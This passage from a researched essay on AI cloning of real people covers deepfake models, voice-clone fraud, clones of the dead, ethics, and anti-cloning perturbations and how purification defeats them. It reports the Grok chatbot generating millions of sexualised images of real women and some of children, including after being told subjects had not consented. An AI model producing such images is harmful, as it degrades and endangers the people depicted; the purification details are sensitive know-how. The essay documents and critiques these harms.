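Grammarly's Expert Review used Angwin's name, but it is less clear that it cloned her. A suggestion like "Sharpen the opening" is too common among editors to count as an imitation of any one of them. LegalReader's *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over “Expert Review” AI Feature* (2026) quotes Angwin's complaint that the edits were "making the sentences worse, more complex".

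One way to test whether the software imitated Angwin is to remove her name from a comment and see whether a colleague who knew her editing could still recognise it as hers. If the comment would work just as well under Stephen King's name, the software had attached a famous name to generic advice, which is closer to forging a signature. Most of the comments quoted in the complaint look generic. One about simplifying the description of a tracker suits a journalist who covers privacy, but the draft was presumably about trackers, so another editor might have made the same comment.

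Expert Review could still be considered a poor clone of Angwin's judgement, although it made no serious attempt to imitate her prose. If Grammarly did use her articles to work out what she would advise, it was trying to predict what a particular person would say, as the interview-based simulations do. McIlroy-Young and colleagues' definition of a mimetic model covers simulating how someone would behave in a new situation, so it would probably include such a system even if its predictions were bad.

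The comments were probably not clones of her writing, but that does little to excuse them. A model doesn't need to imitate someone well if the right name is attached. Readers of Stephen King might notice that a comment sounded nothing like him, but the obscure academics on Grammarly's list had less protection because most users had never read their work. The quality of the imitation may not matter much legally either. Schneider explains that right-of-publicity claims depend on whether a company used someone's identity commercially, and that copying a recognisable style can create a legal risk even without a name.

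## What harm do clones do, and how common is it?

Sexual images are the best-documented harm from cloning, and most of the people they depict are women. An AI model can make one from an ordinary photo by keeping the person's face and inventing a naked body or a sexual pose. Nobody knows how many such images exist, since people can make them at home and show them to no one. Researchers count what they can see, such as models on public websites, images on social networks and survey answers.

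### Sexual images and the models that make them

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 ready-made models of real people that uploaders had tagged "celebrity" on a large model-sharing website. Users downloaded them 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Most were LoRA add-ons to a base model. The study also examined 2,083 models from that site and Hugging Face more closely and found that 96% depicted women.

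Uploaders used the "celebrity" tag loosely. More than a thousand of the models also had an Instagram tag, and at least one depicted a woman with fewer than 10,000 followers there. About half of the uploaders had posted only one model, but a few had posted many, including one who had posted 975.

The study is good evidence that models of real women were easy to get, but it doesn't show how many sexual images people made with them. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the models "sexy" but only 77 of them "nude". The site banned sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a good reason to leave such tags off. The researchers decided on ethical grounds not to generate any images, and one download could lead to thousands of sexual images or to none.

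The site banned content depicting real people in May 2025, according to a news report cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). Copies that people had already downloaded still work.

In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 41 days of posts from an anonymous image board in early 2026 and used software to identify 24,105 fake sexual images. About 56% showed people who weren't celebrities, and requests for fakes of ordinary people outnumbered requests for celebrities by nearly three to one. This matters for someone like the schoolteacher, because somebody who knows her might request a fake nude of her even though a stranger has little reason to.

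Cui and colleagues describe a big shift towards ordinary people, who made up only 4.7% of targets in earlier research. It is hard to conclude this from one image board, because the best-known site in the earlier research allowed only celebrities. The software also misclassified 12 of 100 test images when sorting celebrities from everyone else. Even so, the measured share of ordinary people would have to be very inaccurate for them to be only a minor part of what this board produces.

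### What happened with Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress women in photos that other people had posted. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted the images it made publicly, often where the woman and her followers could see them. One woman wrote "I didn't give you my permission" under a sexualised image of herself.

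Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine days. Three groups estimated how many of Grok's images were sexual.

| Who counted | Images examined | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues, for the New York Times | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
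| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | Anyone in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | 65% |
| AI Forensics | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | Anyone in minimal clothing | 53% |

Based on these shares, the newspaper's estimate is at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, and the Center's is about 3 million of men, women and children. The estimates are closer than they seem. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 81% of the people in minimal clothing appeared to be women. Women in minimal clothing therefore account for about 43% of all the images, close to the newspaper's 41%.

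All three groups relied heavily on software and classified images by their content, not by whether the person was real or had consented. Musk's bikini picture would count as sexualised under the Center's definition, even though he shared it himself. The Center's figure of 3 million is therefore an estimate of sexualised images over eleven days, not of people wronged or of images that wronged somebody. But users were openly asking Grok to alter photos of real women, and even a small fraction of 3 million would be a lot of abuse in that time. For comparison, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

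Other early figures varied widely. Indicator, a publication about online deception, quotes an AI detection company's estimate of about one non-consensual sexual image a minute on 31 December, while the technology site TechSpot reported thousands an hour. The newspaper's total works out at more than 8,000 an hour. The company's estimate was deliberately conservative and covered only images it had observed, so it doesn't really contradict the others.

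The estimate for sexualised images of children is the most serious figure and one of the least certain. The Center found 101 such images in its sample and scaled this up to about 23,000. Because the count was so small, the total could plausibly be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000 through chance alone. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images were generated. This treats the estimate as a minimum and assumes that every image in the Center's category was abuse material, though the category included children in swimwear. However, Indicator reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, separately found that people had used Grok's standalone app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13.

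X limited image generation to paying users on 8 January, and the following week it barred users from asking its public Grok account for images of real people in revealing clothing. The second restriction did not at first apply to the app or the website. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that Grok was still hosting such images. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok made sexualised images even when told that the people in them had not consented. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, began investigating X in January. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open in October, with no finding on the Grok images.

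Researchers would need better access to the platforms to count cases more accurately. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh complains that X blocked research by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch into sexual fakes on the network.

### What surveys of victims and schools add

Surveys can get closer to the number of victims, because they count people instead of files. In a 2023 survey of more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, Umbach and colleagues found that 2.2% said someone had made or shared, or threatened to share, a sexual fake of them. Thorn, an American child-protection charity, reported in 2025 that about 6% of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 said they had been targets. Both figures could be too low, since people can only report images they know about.

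Hawkins and colleagues cite two surveys that measure different things. In one, 15% of American high school students had heard about a sexual fake of someone connected with their school. Hundreds of those students could have heard about the same fake, so the share who were victims could be far lower than 15%. In the other, 13% of British teenagers had some experience of a nude fake. The charity behind that survey described them as having "encountered" one, which is much broader than being shown in one.

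So a reasonable guess is that a few per cent of people know they have been targeted, with higher rates among the young. But the larger survey was done before tools were as easy to use as Grok, so its figure is probably out of date.

### How fraudsters use a cloned voice

In a distress scam, someone gets a call from what sounds like a relative in serious trouble. The schoolteacher's mother might hear her daughter's voice sobbing that she has crashed the car. Another caller, posing as a lawyer or police officer, might then take over and say where to send money. The cloned voice only has to convince a frightened person over the phone for a few seconds. SecureWorld, a cybersecurity news site, reports that these scams used to focus on grandparents but now involve a wider range of relatives and friends.

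Cloned voices help fraudsters steal from companies because staff are often told to confirm unusual payments by phone. If an employee is suspicious of an email that appears to come from the boss and requests a transfer, a call in the boss's voice can reassure them. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong doubted such an email but was reassured by a video call with what looked like the finance chief and several colleagues. Everyone else on the call was fake, and the employee sent the fraudsters about $25 million.

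The FBI's complaint centre counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time in its report for 2025. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the centre received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. The table compares some of those losses with the totals for each type of crime, which come mostly from an FBI summary.

| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | AI share |
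|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |
| Business email compromise | $3 billion | $30 million | 1% |
| Technical support fraud | $2.1 billion | $19 million | 1% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2% |
| All internet crime | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4% |

Very little of this can be attributed to cloned voices. Distress scams that used them cost just over $5 million, well under 1% of the AI total. The other categories combine cloning with other uses of AI. Investment fraud includes cloned celebrities recommending a scheme in fake videos, but AI can also help with parts of a scheme that don't imitate anyone. Business email compromise covers both an email written by a chatbot and a phone call in the boss's cloned voice.

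The FBI counts a case as AI-related only if the complainant mentions AI, and it warns that many victims don't realise AI was involved. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* also reports that the true total could be higher. Some cases may also be wrongly counted as AI-related. Scammers were imitating distressed grandchildren long before voice cloning existed, and a victim who has since read about cloning may assume that it explains the call. People in listening experiments mistook real voices for synthetic ones about a third of the time, so victims' guesses aren't very reliable evidence either way.

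Figures from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, are larger but even less specific. Digital Watch's *US FTC reveals record losses from imposter scams in 2025* puts losses to imposter scams at $3.5 billion, nearly three times the 2020 figure. Agostino's (2026) *Imposter Scams Led Fraud Reports to the FTC for Fifth Straight Year* gives the FTC's breakdown by who the fraudster pretended to be, with $1 billion lost to fake businesses and $920 million to fake government officials. It also notes that most people who reported a scam lost nothing. Some of the costliest scams began with a fake security alert from a bank, which doesn't require cloning anybody, so the $3.5 billion is not a measure of losses to voice cloning.

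Many people never report fraud. An FTC official quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* said that reported losses are a fraction of the real ones. The Consumer Federation of America tried to correct for this and put AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That is about seven times the FBI's figure, and the Federation's estimate for all online crime exceeds the FBI's total by the same ratio. If the Federation just scaled up the FBI's number, its estimate contains no new information about AI.

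On the best reading of these numbers, cloned-voice fraud is real and sometimes ruinous, but still a small part of all fraud. Fraudsters are very successful with text messages, which don't require a cloned voice.

### Who loses work to a clone?

A narrator can lose a job to a clone of her own voice or to a synthetic voice that imitates nobody in particular, and she loses the same income either way. Requiring companies to get her permission before cloning her voice would only help in the first case.

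In a 2024 lawsuit, the American voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage allege that anonymous clients hired them online for small recording jobs, and that a company called Lovo then sold imitations of their voices under invented names. Lehrman found out when he heard his own voice on a podcast about AI. If their allegations are true, Lovo used the actors' own recordings to compete with them for voice work.

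Online creators have similar complaints. In June 2026, Tana Mongeau, who has millions of followers, saw an advertisement for a voice model and posted, "Why is this like my voice. Help", according to Digiday's *The Rundown*. The company, Miso Labs, didn't respond to Digiday, so the resemblance could be a coincidence. But its co-founder had confirmed that another of its voices was based on the creator Salman Khan, adding "Pls don't sue us". Digiday warns that clones could take attention and income from creators, which is plausible, but it doesn't identify a deal that either creator lost.

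Some creators have tried selling clones of themselves. Khaby Lame, a TikTok star, agreed to a deal reportedly worth $975 million that included the rights to his digital twin. The buyer's share price has since fallen by more than 90%, so the figure probably reflects the buyer's optimism more than the value of a likeness.

Surveys do little to fill the gap. In early 2024, 36% of translators and 26% of illustrators told Britain's Society of Authors that they had already lost work to generative AI, but the survey didn't distinguish between people whose own style a client had copied and people a client had replaced with generic AI work. The evidence on voice actors and narrators consists mostly of individual cases and union warnings. Generic replacement is probably the bigger threat to their income, because it affects everyone at once and clients don't have to risk a lawsuit. Clients might still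 choose cloning because listeners have found clones more lifelike than AI voices that aren't modelled on a real person.

### Reputation and politics

In January 2024 a recording spread online in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School in Maryland, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks about students and staff. Eiswert received threats and went on leave. About three months later, the police announced that the recording was fake and arrested the school's athletic director. In 2025 the athletic director accepted a conviction for disrupting school activities, without admitting guilt, and was sentenced to four months in jail.

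The same month, thousands of voters in New Hampshire got a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, urging them not to vote in the state's primary. A political consultant, Steve Kramer, admitted commissioning it and said he wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. Regulators fined him $6 million, though a jury later acquitted him of criminal charges. Biden won the primary easily, and nobody has shown that the call changed the result.

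The president was much better protected than the principal, because journalists could check with the White House within hours and voters already had firm opinions about Biden. Eiswert had only his word against a recording, and many people at his school were prepared to believe the recording. The schoolteacher would be in Eiswert's position. Two cases can't show how often this happens, and these are among the few that attracted a police investigation and national news coverage. A fake that circulates only among the parents of one class would probably not appear in any statistics.

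### Clones of the dead

Jennifer Crecente was 18 when her former boyfriend murdered her in Texas in 2006. In October 2024 her father, Drew Crecente, received an automatic alert that her name had appeared on a new web page. Someone had used her name and yearbook photo to make a chatbot on Character.AI. The Washington Post reported that the chatbot had already been used in at least 69 chats. Character.AI deleted it after her uncle protested publicly.

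The chatbot described her as a video game journalist, which she never was. Her uncle is one, so perhaps its creator or the software had confused the two. As with Grammarly's comments under Julia Angwin's name, the chatbot probably didn't imitate the person it was presented as. That didn't comfort her father, who had found his daughter's face being used to advertise a cheerful character who wasn't her.

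Later cases involve better imitations. In May 2025 an Arizona court watched a video in which an imitation of Christopher Pelkey, whom another driver had shot dead in 2021, forgave his killer. Pelkey's sister had written the words. She said she wasn't ready to forgive the man but believed her brother would have been. The judge praised the video before passing sentence. Few people would call the video malicious, but it attributed a statement about a criminal case to someone who could neither approve nor correct it.

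Strangers have been less careful with the dead. In October 2025 OpenAI stopped its video app, Sora, from depicting Martin Luther King Jr. after users made disrespectful videos and his estate complained. Indicator reports that, during the Grok episode, a user had Grok put a bikini on the body of Renée Good, a woman killed by an immigration officer in Minneapolis on 7 January. The only evidence on clones of the dead is individual cases like these, so it is not known how common they are. The harm to the living is clear enough, because families have to see the clones. Philosophers have long debated whether anyone can also wrong the dead person.

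### Can a clone wrong someone it does not harm?

When the former pupil builds a chatbot from the schoolteacher's blog and talks to it in private, the teacher loses no money, work or reputation, and nobody is deceived. If the pupil wrongs her by doing this, it can't be because of the effects on her life.

The argument from autonomy is that people are entitled to decide how they present themselves, and to whom. The teacher talks one way to pupils, another way to her sister, and doesn't talk to some people at all. The pupil has got around all of those decisions. McIlroy-Young and colleagues make a version of this argument when they worry about people rehearsing conversations on a model of somebody else. The argument gets stronger as the imitation gets better, because an accurate model reveals how the teacher would respond to something she never chose to discuss.

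The argument from dignity is that cloning a person treats them as raw material. In *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* (2021), the philosopher Adrienne de Ruiter argues that faces and voices are so closely tied to identity that people should have a moral right not to appear in realistic fakes they would object to. De Ruiter thinks some deepfakes are acceptable, depending on whether the person would object, whether the fake deceives viewers, and what the maker intended.

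However, people imitate each other constantly, usually without being expected to ask permission. Comedians do impressions of politicians, novelists put real people into books, and teenagers imitate their teachers. Most people have also had imaginary arguments with someone they know. If a pupil may imagine what a teacher would say, or write it down as a story, it isn't obvious why using a computer should make it wrong. A person's objection can't be enough to settle the matter, since the target of a good satire nearly always objects.

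A 2020 paper by Carl Öhman describes a puzzle about sexual fakes that it calls the pervert's dilemma. Most people think it is wrong to make a sexual fake of someone without permission, even for private use, but don't think sexual fantasies are wrong, even though neither affects the person. Öhman argues that sexual fakes can't be judged one at a time because they are part of a wider practice that degrades women. The figures on who appears in these fakes fit that description.

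A more practical difference is that a file, unlike a fantasy, can leak, whether through a hacked account, a stolen laptop or its maker deciding to share it after a quarrel. Making one exposes the woman to a serious risk for somebody else's enjoyment, which seems wrong even if no harm follows, just as drunk driving is wrong even when nobody is hurt. This argument is strong for a realistic sexual image but much weaker for a chatbot that gives homework advice in the style of an old blog, where a leak would mostly embarrass the pupil.

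That suggests treating private clones differently depending on what they show and what harm they could do if they leaked. The objection to the pupil's chatbot has some merit, but it is more like the objection to reading someone's old letters than the objection to making fake nudes of them. It is also easily resolved by asking her permission.

Permission can make a large difference even when the raw material is the same. Jennifer Wexton, a member of the US Congress, lost much of her ability to speak to a degenerative brain disease. In July 2024 she used a cloned voice, built from recordings of her old speeches, to address the House of Representatives in words she had chosen. Those recordings were public, so anyone could have made a similar clone without her permission and used it to say things she had not chosen to say.

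## Can people alter what they publish so that it cannot be cloned?

People can't stop strangers from saving their photos, but they can alter the photos before posting them. Researchers have built software that adds a faint pattern, called a protective perturbation, to a photo or recording. The pattern is meant to spoil any clone made from the file without bothering most people who see or hear it. It often works in the laboratory, but it is much less reliable once the file has been online for a while or someone has tried to remove the pattern.

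### A change of eight levels

A digital photo stores three numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Protection software can change any of these numbers, but usually by no more than 8, a limit written as 8/255. If a spot on the teacher's cheek has a red value of 200, the protected photo can have anything from 192 to 208 there. A change of 8, about 3% of the full range, is hard to see in a busy picture but can show up as a faint texture on plain skin or sky.

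Within this limit, the software looks for the change that does the most damage to a clone. *No Way To Steal My Face*, which introduces a defence called IDGuardian, gives the problem in roughly this form:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \text{Sim}\big(x,\ G(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le \frac{8}{255}$$

Here $x$ is the original photo, $\delta$ (delta) is the change added to it, and $G$ is the cloning method, which turns the protected photo into a new picture. "Sim" measures how alike the two faces are, usually by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest change to any single number in the photo.

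A photo 512 pixels square contains 786,432 of these numbers, so the software can't try every combination. It also doesn't have the cloner's model, so it uses another model as a stand-in. It runs the photo through the stand-in, calculates whether raising or lowering each number would make the clone worse, and moves every number a small step in that direction:

$$x_{k+1}=\Pi\big(x_k+\alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big)$$

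$L$ measures how badly the cloning goes, and $\nabla_x L$ is how $L$ changes with each number in the photo. The step size is $\alpha$ (alpha), and $\Pi$ (pi) brings any number that has gone past the limit back within it. IDGuardian repeats this 200 times. Random speckle of the same strength would do much less, because its effects on the model mostly cancel out.

A higher limit gives stronger protection but a worse photo. In *Latent Diffusion Unlearning*, Devulapally, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried limits from 4/255 to 32/255. Clones got steadily worse as the limit rose, but at the top of the range the photos were too damaged to be worth posting. They settled on 10/255.

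### Fine-tuning, face encoders and style

Fine-tuning is hard to disrupt because the cloner's model keeps changing as it trains on the photos. Anti-DreamBooth, a 2023 defence against the DreamBooth method, therefore simulates that training, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Fragile by Design* (2025). It trains a stand-in model on photos of the person, alters the photos to make that model's error as large as possible, trains the stand-in on the altered photos, and repeats. The error is the noise-prediction loss that the cloner's fine-tuning tries to reduce. AdvDM, a simpler defence from 2023, keeps the stand-in's weights fixed and looks for changes to the photos that raise its average error over many random samples of noise.

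A large error can ruin a clone even though training is meant to reduce errors. Park, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, adopt an explanation from earlier work. The fine-tuned model learns to compensate for the hidden pattern, then does the same in every picture it generates, where there is no pattern to cancel.

Reference conditioning needs a different defence. A face encoder has fixed weights, so protection software only needs to move the photo's embedding away from the person's real one. Protections against fine-tuning don't do this. *DLADiff* (Jia, Miao and colleagues, 2025) tested four of them, including Anti-DreamBooth, and found that the embedding of a protected photo still had a similarity of at least 0.95 to the original's. Clones that InstantID made from those photos scored about 0.61 for similarity to the person. Adding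 a second layer of changes aimed at face encoders reduced the score to about 0.05.

Using Anti-DreamBooth would have guarded the teacher's photos against someone training a model on them, but a pupil with a phone app is much more likely to upload a single photo.

Glaze is a tool that alters artworks to protect an artist's style. According to *Glaze* (2023), the paper that introduced it, a model trained on the altered artworks learns the wrong style, so its pictures look recognisably different from the artist's own. That could help an illustrator whose clients might otherwise use imitations, but Glaze isn't designed to stop anyone from copying a person's face.

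### What happens to protected photos after posting

Photos rarely stay exactly as their owners saved them, because websites compress and resize them and people share screenshots. *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?* (Sun, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight defences on 100 portraits before and after ordinary compression and resizing. It compared each fake made from a protected photo with the fake that the same software made from the unprotected original, on a scale where 1 means the two are identical.

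The scores for four defences against talking-face videos rose from between 0.47 and 0.54 to between 0.65 and 0.71 after this handling. The biggest change was for DF-RAP, from 0.51 to 0.88, even though its developers had designed this defence against face editing to survive compression by social networks. All eight defences became weaker, although one of them, FaceShield, had made little difference on this measure even before the handling. A score of 0.7 still means some damage to the fake, but the researchers concluded that none of the defences was reliable after this routine handling.

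Nobody in that test was trying to defeat the protection. Deliberately processing a protected file so that the perturbation loses its effect is called purification. Chen and colleagues tested four defences against fine-tuning by protecting photos of one person, purifying them in three ways and fine-tuning a model on the results. The defences had an advantage because they used the same base model and training caption as the cloner.

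| Defence | Similarity to the person, protected | Similarity after purification | Portraits with no detectable face, protected | Portraits with no detectable face after purification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | – | 13% | – |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.40 | 0.55–0.66 | 90% | 20–30% |
| SimAC | 0.50 | 0.66–0.71 | 100% | 13–30% |
| DisDiff | 0.57 | 0.67–0.70 | 87% | 13–23% |
| HF-ADB | 0.65 | 0.63–0.65 | 13% | 10–26% |

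The first row shows an unprotected person for comparison. Three of the defences worked before purification, while HF-ADB barely did. The three were especially effective when the researchers requested a portrait, and SimAC then left no detectable face in any picture. None of them worked well after purification, although Anti-DreamBooth kept some of its effect against the weakest of the three purification methods.

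These figures come from one person's photos, so the exact numbers may not hold for other people. But the researchers saw the same pattern when they tested SimAC on a second person, and the drop in protection is too large and consistent to be peculiar to one person. Purification took less than ten seconds per photo, while Park and colleagues, using different hardware, needed about 92 seconds to protect a single photo with Anti-DreamBooth.

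Chen and colleagues also found that many protected photos had visible stripes or ripples. A cloner who noticed these would know to purify the photos, and one who didn't would probably guess this when the first clone came out badly.

Purification no longer requires specialised software either. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary image models can remove many kinds of protective perturbation, and that larger and more advanced models do it better. This is bad for defenders because developers have strong commercial reasons to keep improving those models.

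### What newer defences claim

Several newer defences do better, at least under the conditions their developers tested. Devulapally and colleagues designed theirs to withstand purification. It changes the compressed form in which a diffusion model represents the photo, then turns the result back into a picture, rather than adjusting pixels directly. After moderate purification of celebrity portraits, clones scored 0.58 for similarity to the person, compared with 0.78 to 0.84 for four older defences. Clones showed the right face only after very heavy purification. Chen and colleagues note that heavy purification can distort a photo's details, so a cloner who used it might still get a less accurate face.

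Jia and colleagues' defence covers fine-tuning and face encoders, but its effect on fine-tuning depended on how the cloner worded the request. For one set of celebrity portraits, similarity fell from 0.58 to 0.10 when the request matched the caption used to build the protection. When the wording differed slightly, similarity fell only from 0.36 to 0.26, and a real cloner is unlikely to choose the defender's wording.

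IDGuardian is also designed to work against both routes. Its developers tested it on seven cloning methods with a limit of 8/255, having used only one of them to build the perturbations. Similarity fell from 0.38 to 0.04 with an early face encoder, IP-Adapter, but only from 0.68 to 0.44 with a newer system called InfiniteID. With DreamBooth it fell from 0.53 to 0.34, no better than AdvDM's result in the same test. Common processing and one purification method raised the IP-Adapter score from 0.04 to between 0.13 and 0.22, still well below the unprotected 0.38. The developers also report lower similarity on four commercial services, including Seedream 4.0 and Kling, which is encouraging because these are closer to what the teacher's pupils would use.

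Park and colleagues mainly wanted to make protection faster. Most defences run a new optimisation for every photo, while theirs trains a small diffusion model once and then uses it to generate a perturbation for each new photo in about a second. On photos of 20 celebrities, it reduced the clones' similarity to the real person from 0.45 to 0.11, and 39% of the clones had no detectable face. PhotoGuard, the best of nine other defences, reduced similarity to 0.18. On paintings, Park's method reduced the similarity of imitations to the artist's style from 0.38 to 0.16.

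These results used a perturbation limit of 12/255, and the protected photos looked more altered than those from any other defence. When the researchers weakened the perturbation until it was about as visible as the other defences' changes, similarity rose only slightly, to 0.12.

With a high-end graphics card, the teacher could protect all 200 of her photos in three and a half minutes, at about a second each. Anti-DreamBooth would take about five hours, and MetaCloak, the slowest defence in the comparison, would take nearly four days.

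Most of these tests used versions of Stable Diffusion released in 2022 and 2023. Researchers choose them because anyone can download and fine-tune them, but these versions are far behind the commercial models that make the best clones today. Researchers would have to test whether a defence that works on Stable Diffusion 1.5 also works on GPT-Image-2.

### Protecting a voice

Voice protection follows the same principle, but the limit has to work differently because a change that nobody would notice under a loud vowel can be an obvious hiss in the pause after it. AntiFake, an early defence from 2023, includes sound quality in its optimisation, giving up a little protection for a cleaner recording. SafeSpeech, from 2025, is designed to disrupt both the training of voice models and zero-shot cloning.

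*Silence-the-Mimic* (Xu, 2026) uses psychoacoustic masking, the tendency of a loud sound to hide quieter ones at nearby frequencies. It divides the recording into a grid of short moments and narrow frequency bands, and estimates how loud a sound must be in each cell for a listener to hear it over the rest. It keeps its changes below that level in the inaudible cells and allows only small changes in the audible ones.

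Within those limits, it tries to make the recording's speaker embedding resemble somebody else's:

$$L=\lVert e-e'\rVert_1+\big(1-\cos(e,e')\big)$$

Here $e$ is the embedding of the protected recording and $e'$ is the embedding of a chosen stranger's voice. The first term adds up the differences between the two lists of numbers, and the second is smallest when the two embeddings point in the same direction. Xu found that moving the embedding towards a real person's voice usually gave better sound quality than only moving it away from the original.

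Xu protected 500 recordings of 100 people, cloned the voices with four open models, and used three speaker-recognition programs to compare each clone with the real person. With three of the models, two of the three programs rejected at least 95% of the clones. With the fourth model, no program rejected more than 68%. The protection software had access to each model's speaker encoder, an advantage the teacher wouldn't have.

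A more realistic test used ElevenLabs, whose models are secret. The recognition software rejected 71.5% of clones made from recordings protected by Silence-the-Mimic and 81.8% of those made from recordings protected by AntiFake. AntiFake's predicted sound quality was worse, at 2.3 out of 5 against 3.4 for Silence-the-Mimic. Xu doesn't say how many ElevenLabs clones of unprotected recordings the software would have rejected, so some of these rejections may not be due to the protection. Roughly three in ten of the Silence-the-Mimic clones still passed, and someone who can generate as many clones as they like needs only one that passes.

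*SceneGuard* (Sang and Liu, 2025) makes an audible change instead of an inaudible one. It adds background noise that suits the recording, such as traffic behind a street interview, and adjusts the noise's loudness from moment to moment to hide the speaker's identity. The idea is that noise-removal software will struggle to separate such sounds from the speech without damaging both.

The idea is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. The main result, a 5.5% drop in speaker similarity, comes from comparing the protected recordings with the originals. Sang and Liu did not train a voice model on the protected recordings and check how the clones sounded. They did test zero-shot cloning, where the share of successful clones fell from 20.0% to 13.3%. However, that cloning system already failed four times out of five on clean recordings, so it wasn't much of a threat, and the percentages would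 fit a drop from three successes in 15 attempts to two.

Some attempts to clean protected recordings reportedly made the protection stronger. However, cleaning can damage the voice even in unprotected recordings, and a cloner who got worse results from it would stop using it.

### Do voice protections survive purification?

*RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of voice protections, covering 18 modern open models. SafeSpeech and a variant called SPEC disrupted most of them. Running SPEC-protected recordings through a standard noise-removal program helped some models a little, but in most cases the clones still sounded less like the speaker than clones made from unprotected recordings.

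Voices may only seem easier to protect than faces because that program was designed to remove noises such as traffic and echo, not protective perturbations. In 2025, Fan and colleagues built a purifier specifically for protected speech, and it was much more effective. *TTS-Guard* (2026) reports that this purifier reduced AntiFake's protection rate from 97% to 41%. Xu tested Silence-the-Mimic against only four basic kinds of purification, which left rejection rates above 90%, so it is unclear how it would perform against a purifier like Fan and colleagues'.

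Jin and colleagues also found that many models produced worse clones from recordings with ordinary background noise, which gives SceneGuard's approach some support. The teacher might get a little protection without any effort if the podcast host recorded her in a noisy café.

### A published file stays the same while cloning improves

A more basic objection to all of these defences is that the teacher has to choose a perturbation before she posts a photo, while a cloner can choose a method at any time afterwards. If a new model or a better purifier appears in three years, the cloner can use it on the photo she posted today. She can upload a better-protected version, but she can't change the copies other people have already saved. The protection would have to withstand every method invented for as long as anyone might want to clone her.

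Protective perturbations can't be updated in copies that other people have already saved, whereas a company that discovers a weakness in its software can usually send everyone an update. An encrypted letter sent to an enemy carries a similar risk, because the enemy can keep it until somebody breaks the code. But good encryption has strong mathematical arguments behind it, while the evidence for protective perturbations is mostly that they defeated the models their developers tried.

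There is also a little evidence that protection carries over between models. Devulapally and colleagues built perturbations with one version of Stable Diffusion and tested them on another, and found some protection in both directions. Perturbations built with version 2.1 were somewhat more effective on the older version 1.5, but those built with 1.5 were somewhat less effective on 2.1. The weaker result matters more because cloners move to newer models, though two versions of one model can't establish a trend.

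Some protections may last despite this objection, because a cloner may never learn that a better purifier exists, and some future models may happen to be more sensitive to old perturbations. But the teacher cannot know in advance which of her photos will stay protected.

### Twenty photos out of two hundred

A cloner can also simply use unprotected copies. Suppose the teacher applies a protective perturbation to the next 20 photos she posts, so that 20 of her 200 public photos are protected. The other 180 are far more than a cloner needs, since even fine-tuning can work with three to five.

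If someone picks one photo at random, there is a 90% chance that it is unprotected. If they pick five, the chance that all five are unprotected is

$$\frac{180}{200}\times\frac{179}{199}\times\frac{178}{198}\times\frac{177}{197}\times\frac{176}{196}\approx 0.59$$

If the cloner doesn't look at the photos first, the chance of picking five protected ones is about one in 160,000. A cloner who got a strange result could try again with different photos.

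She could replace the 180 old photos with protected versions, which is now quick to do, but that wouldn't affect the copies in datasets, on other websites or on the phones of people she knows. The school and parents who took photos on school trips may also have their own pictures of her. The podcast is harder to protect because the host controls the file, listeners have downloaded it, and a cloner needs only a few clean seconds of the ten minutes. Perturbations don't help much with her blog either, because she can't change many words without readers noticing.

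Someone with no photos online would gain much more. The parents of a newborn could protect every picture from the start, leaving no unprotected ones to find. But that protection would have to work against decades of new cloning methods, and nobody can promise that it would.

### What protection is still good for

The best reply to these objections is that protection can be useful without being unbreakable, because most people who clone someone they know aren't experts. A pupil who wants a fake picture of the teacher may try one photo in one app, get a distorted face and lose interest.

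Purification also has drawbacks for the attacker, even when it works. *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* (2026) studied the related problem of identifying speakers whose voices had been disguised by software. Most purification methods weakened the protection but also distorted the recordings, which made the attack less effective. One method removed almost all of the protection at lower strengths, but it still added work for the attacker.

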